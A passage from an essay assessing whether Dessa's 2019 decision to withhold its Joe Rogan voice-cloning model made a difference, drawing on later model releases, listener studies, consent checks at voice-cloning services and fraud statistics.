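Retraining a detector would require new fakes. Lyu's later detector did worse on voices from vocoders missing from its training data, according to Communications of the ACM. The month Dessa released its program, Google, Facebook and Lyu's group all released or announced collections of fake videos for training detectors. A large set of RealTalk clips might have been more useful than a baseline detector, though someone could also have used the clips to train another Rogan clone.

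Detection has still not caught up with generation. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports tests of more than a dozen online tools for spotting AI-generated media. Many did well on some material, but it was hard to rely on any of them for a definitive answer.

### When people have something safer to use

Withholding is easier to justify when people can act on a warning alone. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had promptly told the US government and would not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics.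 Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards by years, to the first half of 2027.

An organisation can make the same move without knowing how the attack works. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that on 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged a faster switch, with support from eight large technology companies. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green had written that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026).

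Green was writing just after Anthropic had publicly described two earlier attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. The company became more secretive when the danger was greater, as one would hope from a publication norm.

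Even so, this was not responsible disclosure in the usual sense, because nobody can patch the mathematics and the companies gave no date for publishing it. The secrecy also caused alarm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the process "messy and confusing" and describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. Anthropic had added to the confusion by publishing an unrelated, theoretical attack on post-quantum algorithms two days before the government's warning. Bitcoin plunged as investors tried to work out what had happened.

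People have no such replacement for their voices. A company can insist on calling back, and a family can agree on a password, but nobody can switch to a voice that software cannot copy.

The public at least got a second opinion on the cryptographic discovery, whereas no comparable authority assessed RealTalk. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels.

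### What could outsiders check?

A company that withholds something for safety may also be protecting a product. The law professor Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, calls this the pretext problem. She argues that researchers can explain what a system does and why they are withholding it, even if they don't release everything. Others can then compare the commercial value of secrecy with the credibility of the stated risks, and criticise reasons that "don't pass the laugh test".

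Dessa's reasons pass that test. Impersonation was an obvious risk, and speech was not the company's main business. But Dessa benefited from the publicity, and when Square bought the company nine months later, it praised Dessa's work on deepfake detection. This doesn't show that Dessa was insincere, since a company can have both a good reason and a profitable one.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and others, proposed six norms for the field in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Researchers would report more about their work and routinely discuss its consequences. Research managers would review those consequences earlier and commend staff who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals would make the consequences part of peer review, with a separate process for risky papers.

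The Partnership counts blog posts and open-source code as publication, so its advice to researchers would have covered RealTalk. It asks them to state their contribution and motivation, the likely consequences and the computing power they used. For risky work, it suggests naming legitimate uses and pointing to countermeasures. Dessa had done much of this two years earlier, through its lists of benefits and harms and, later, its detector. Dessa was less clear about its contribution, because it did not explain in its November post how RealTalk differed from the public versions of Tacotron 2. The Partnership also acknowledges that such policies depend on accurate information from researchers, so they cannot solve the pretext problem alone.

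Outsiders could listen to Dessa's clips and run its detector, but they could not tell whether the clips were typical or the best of hundreds. They also could not check Dessa's claim that the model could speak any sentence someone typed, which was central to the danger the company described. Dessa could have let someone test that claim without releasing the model. For example, a reporter could have supplied ten sentences and listened to every recording the model produced.

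## Did withholding voice models make a difference?

Dessa expected voice cloning to advance even if it withheld its model. Gizmodo quotes its prediction that "in the next few years (or even sooner)" a few seconds of audio would be enough for a lifelike copy of anyone's voice. The prediction was right. Free software that worked from five seconds of audio appeared within weeks, though lifelike results took longer. So withholding RealTalk can hardly have slowed the technology much. It may still have protected some people for a while, and similar decisions by larger companies may have done so later, but there is little evidence for either.

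### From eight hours to a few seconds

Dessa's engineers used eight hours of Rogan's speech. A system can copy a voice from far less if it is first trained on many other speakers. That training teaches it how people talk in general, so it only has to learn what is distinctive about the new voice.

Corentin Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège in Belgium, built such a system for his thesis, *Automatic Multispeaker Voice Cloning* (2019). One network, trained to tell speakers apart, turns a short recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. The rest of the system turns text into speech in two steps, as RealTalk did, but uses those numbers to set the voice. Jemine set up the project's GitHub page, *Real-Time-Voice-Cloning* (2019), on 26 May 2019, eleven days after Dessa unveiled its fake Rogan. Synced (2019), an AI news site, reported that he made the code public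 in June and that it could clone a voice from five seconds of audio. By October 2024, more than 52,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project.

Nobody outside Dessa could compare RealTalk with Jemine's tool on the same sentences, because RealTalk was private. But five seconds of speech capture the sound of a voice and very little of how a person pauses, breathes or stresses words, which RealTalk could learn from thousands of examples. Jemine's tool was probably a poor substitute for anyone who wanted a convincing Rogan. It was more useful for making a rough copy of a private person, since few people have eight hours of clean recordings online. For people who do, public tools were good enough by 2021 at the latest, when German researchers used them to clone Angela Merkel's voice.

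Large companies then improved the short-sample approach. Meta's Voicebox (2023) needed two seconds of audio, according to The Stack, a technology news site. OpenAI's Voice Engine, which the company described in 2024, needed 15 seconds, about one two-thousandth of what Dessa used. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* explains that the model learns from recordings and their transcripts to predict the sounds a particular speaker would most probably make when reading a text. Sample length is a poor guide to quality, though, since Jemine's student project needed less audio than Voice Engine but produced worse results.

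By 2026 consumers could get the same convenience from a website. The Consumer Federation of America's *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026) describes a text-to-speech service that clones a voice from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds. Voice cloning had also become practical in live conversation. In April 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to two voice-cloning companies on behalf of the Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She cited security researchers at NCC Group, who found in 2025 that even people with limited skills and money could disguise their voice as someone else's in real time.

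Another company cloned Rogan's own voice well before that. In 2022 Play.ht, a Dubai startup that sells voice software, published an interview between a fake Rogan and a fake Steve Jobs. According to *All Synthetic, All the Time*, an item in The Batch, Play.ht fine-tuned a language model on Jobs's biography and interviews to write the script, and trained a synthetic voice on recordings of each man. The interview was the first episode of a series for which the public could suggest future guests. Three years after Dessa withheld its model so that others couldn't fake Rogan's speech, another company was faking it for publicity. This shows that by 2022 Dessa was not the only company that could clone his voice, though it doesn't show that an amateur could have done so.

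### What other companies held back

Meta did not release Voicebox or its code. It told The Independent that it was withholding them "at this time" because of "the potential risks of misuse". Vice had also used the phrase "at this time" in reporting Dessa's refusal. Unlike Dessa, Meta named no particular harms. OpenAI also held back Voice Engine, which it described in 2024 as "not widely available yet".

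Sesame, a speech startup, took the opposite view and released the code and weights of its *CSM 1B* (2025) on 13 March 2025. A copy was still online in May 2026. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the model could clone a voice from one minute of audio, and that Sesame's only safeguard was a set of guidelines against misuse. The site concluded that open releases had made precautions like OpenAI's "largely ineffective". That is a fair description of 2025, but it doesn't show that the precautions achieved nothing before then. Sesame had also built its model around the design of Llama, a language model released by Meta, which kept its own voice model private.

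Two companies tried a middle course between releasing a voice model and withholding it, which Dessa never did. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, published most of a speech model in 2025 but kept back the encoder, the part that converts a new recording into the numbers the model works from. Without it, people could use only voices that ByteDance had already converted. In *MegaTTS 3*, ByteDance gives "security issues" as the reason and invites researchers to submit clips of up to 24 seconds for it to check and convert. The restriction failed because an outsider supplied a replacement encoder, according to *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a demonstration page that uses it. The page also calls the result "by no means the best voice cloning solution", so anyone stopped by the missing encoder could have used a different tool. A copy of ByteDance's instructions from May 2026 shows that the company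 was still withholding its own encoder.

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, which could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. On 5 September it announced that it had taken down the code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) does not describe the misuse. Outsiders had made a backup, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), on 4 September, and on 6 September they promised to add code for training the model further. Microsoft's own page still linked to one set of the model's weights in May 2026. For a later version, Microsoft supplied only ready-converted voices, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", and asked anyone who wanted a different voice to get in touch.

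VibeVoice is good evidence for one part of Dessa's reasoning, which is that a company unsure about a model can wait and release it later, but can't get the copies back once the model is out.

### Can listeners tell?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people real and AI-generated voices for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, but recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Listeners did worse in the 2021 German study, but the researchers had deliberately degraded the clips, so the difference does not mean that people have improved.

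*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another listening study from 2025, notes as an important limitation that its participants did not know the speakers. People have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools a stranger may not fool a spouse. That is some comfort for families, whom scammers often target by imitating a relative, but less for anyone who knows a voice only from work or podcasts. Gizmodo's reporter had heard a lot of Rogan over the years and still failed Dessa's quiz. A frightened parent on a bad phone line also has much less chance to listen carefully than a volunteer in an experiment.

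### Who checks for consent?

A company that runs a voice model on its own computers can ask for proof of consent and ban people who abuse the service, but Sesame can do neither once someone has downloaded its model. In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports tested how much six companies used this control by trying to clone an employee's voice from existing audio.

Four of the six products, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, let the testers clone a voice once they had ticked a box or made a similar declaration that they had the right to use it, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). PlayHT is the company behind the Rogan and Jobs interview. Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat stronger protection, with Descript asking for a recorded statement of consent, much as Lyrebird had in 2019, but the testers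 found weaknesses in both products. Claburn reports in The Register that four of the companies required only a name and an email address to open an account. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* calls for a technical check that the speaker has agreed.

The test covered what happens when someone makes a clone, not how often companies catch abuse afterwards. Hassan asked ElevenLabs about that a year later, including how many scammers it had banned and how well it blocked its list of "no-go" voices, which covers certain public figures. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, asked state attorneys general and federal regulators to act against Speechify. The federation alleges that the service has "virtually no safeguards against misuse".

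These findings weaken the case that withholding weights protected people. A fraudster who can clone a stranger's voice on a website doesn't need Voicebox, RealTalk or even a graphics card. By 2025 the companies selling access to voice cloning probably had more influence over everyday misuse than the laboratories keeping their models private.

### What the fraud figures leave out

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America quotes this total in its case against Speechify. But the total covers every kind of impostor, including those who use text messages and email, and Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that the FTC had no specific data on cloned voices. Some of the growth had nothing to do with voice cloning. Reports of people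 impersonating the government rose by 40% in 2025, which the FTC attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to its internet crime centre. Investment scams account for $632 million of that. Some of those scams use fake celebrity voices and others use AI only to write messages, but the FBI does not separate the two. The category closest to Dessa's warning about impersonated relatives is the "distress" scam, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to it. Businesses lost $30 million to AI-assisted scams that impersonate executives or suppliers, about 1% of their losses to scams of that type, but the FBI does not say how much of this involved voices.

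All these numbers depend on what victims noticed. Investment scams as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and the FBI takes the gap as proof that many victims do not realise AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would also exist if most of the scammers had not used AI. A frightened person can also make the opposite mistake, hearing a human mimic and later blaming software. There is also no trend to examine, because the FBI's comparison tables for older victims show that it did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024.

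Individual cases have the same weakness. Hassan's letters describe a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. One victim's memory of "my son's voice full of terror" is powerful testimony, but it is not an analysis of the audio. The letters also present the 2019 fraud against a British energy firm as a proven deepfake, although nobody recorded that call.

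There is much less doubt about the robocall that thousands of New Hampshire residents received before the January 2024 presidential primary. A clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote, and a magician from New Orleans said that a Democratic operative had paid him to make the recording. Dessa's 2019 list of misuses included this kind of call.

### Overtaken, or worth the delay?

Dessa's refusal to release its model failed almost from the start as a way of slowing voice cloning. Jemine's code was public within weeks, a synthetic Rogan voice had appeared again within three and a half years, and other laboratories kept improving the technique independently of Dessa. Dessa had predicted most of this, so the failure reflects more on withholding as a long-term policy than on the company's judgement in May 2019.

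The better argument for withholding the model is that a delay of a few years, or even a few months, can be valuable. The delay may have helped Rogan, since nobody could download a polished version of his voice. For everyone else, the benefit depended on how people used the time, and they did not do much with it. Six years after RealTalk, most of the companies that Consumer Reports tested still had no technical check for consent. US regulators outlawed AI-generated voices in scam robocalls only after the fake Biden call. Families still had to rely on advice such as agreeing on a code word, which they could have followed in 2019.

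Dessa may also have set an example. Meta and ByteDance later gave similar reasons for withholding some of their work. But OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was much better known, and any large company has a reputation to protect, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Interviews with the people who made the decisions at Meta and ByteDance, like the ones Shevlane conducted at OpenAI, could show whether anyone had Dessa in mind.

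Better evidence about the delay would have to come mainly from investigators. If police recorded which software fraudsters used and when they started using it, researchers could see whether crimes followed the release of particular models. A rise in fraud with CSM-1B soon after March 2025, for example, would suggest that earlier restraint had kept something useful from criminals. If fraudsters mostly used commercial websites, the restraint probably mattered little. Researchers could also play listeners Dessa's original clips alongside Rogan clones made with the public tools of each later year, which would show when outsiders could match Dessa's quality.

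The absence of known misuse of RealTalk does not show whether withholding it made a difference. Outsiders never had the model, so they could not have misused it, regardless of whether a release would have led to hundreds of frauds or none. Even a count of the frauds that a release would have enabled would overstate the effect of withholding the model, because some of those criminals would have found another tool (the problem of counterfactual possession). VibeVoice is the closest case to a real test, and Microsoft found misuse within eleven days. However, the company did not say how serious the misuse was, and many more people knew how to run a downloaded model by 2025 than in 2019.
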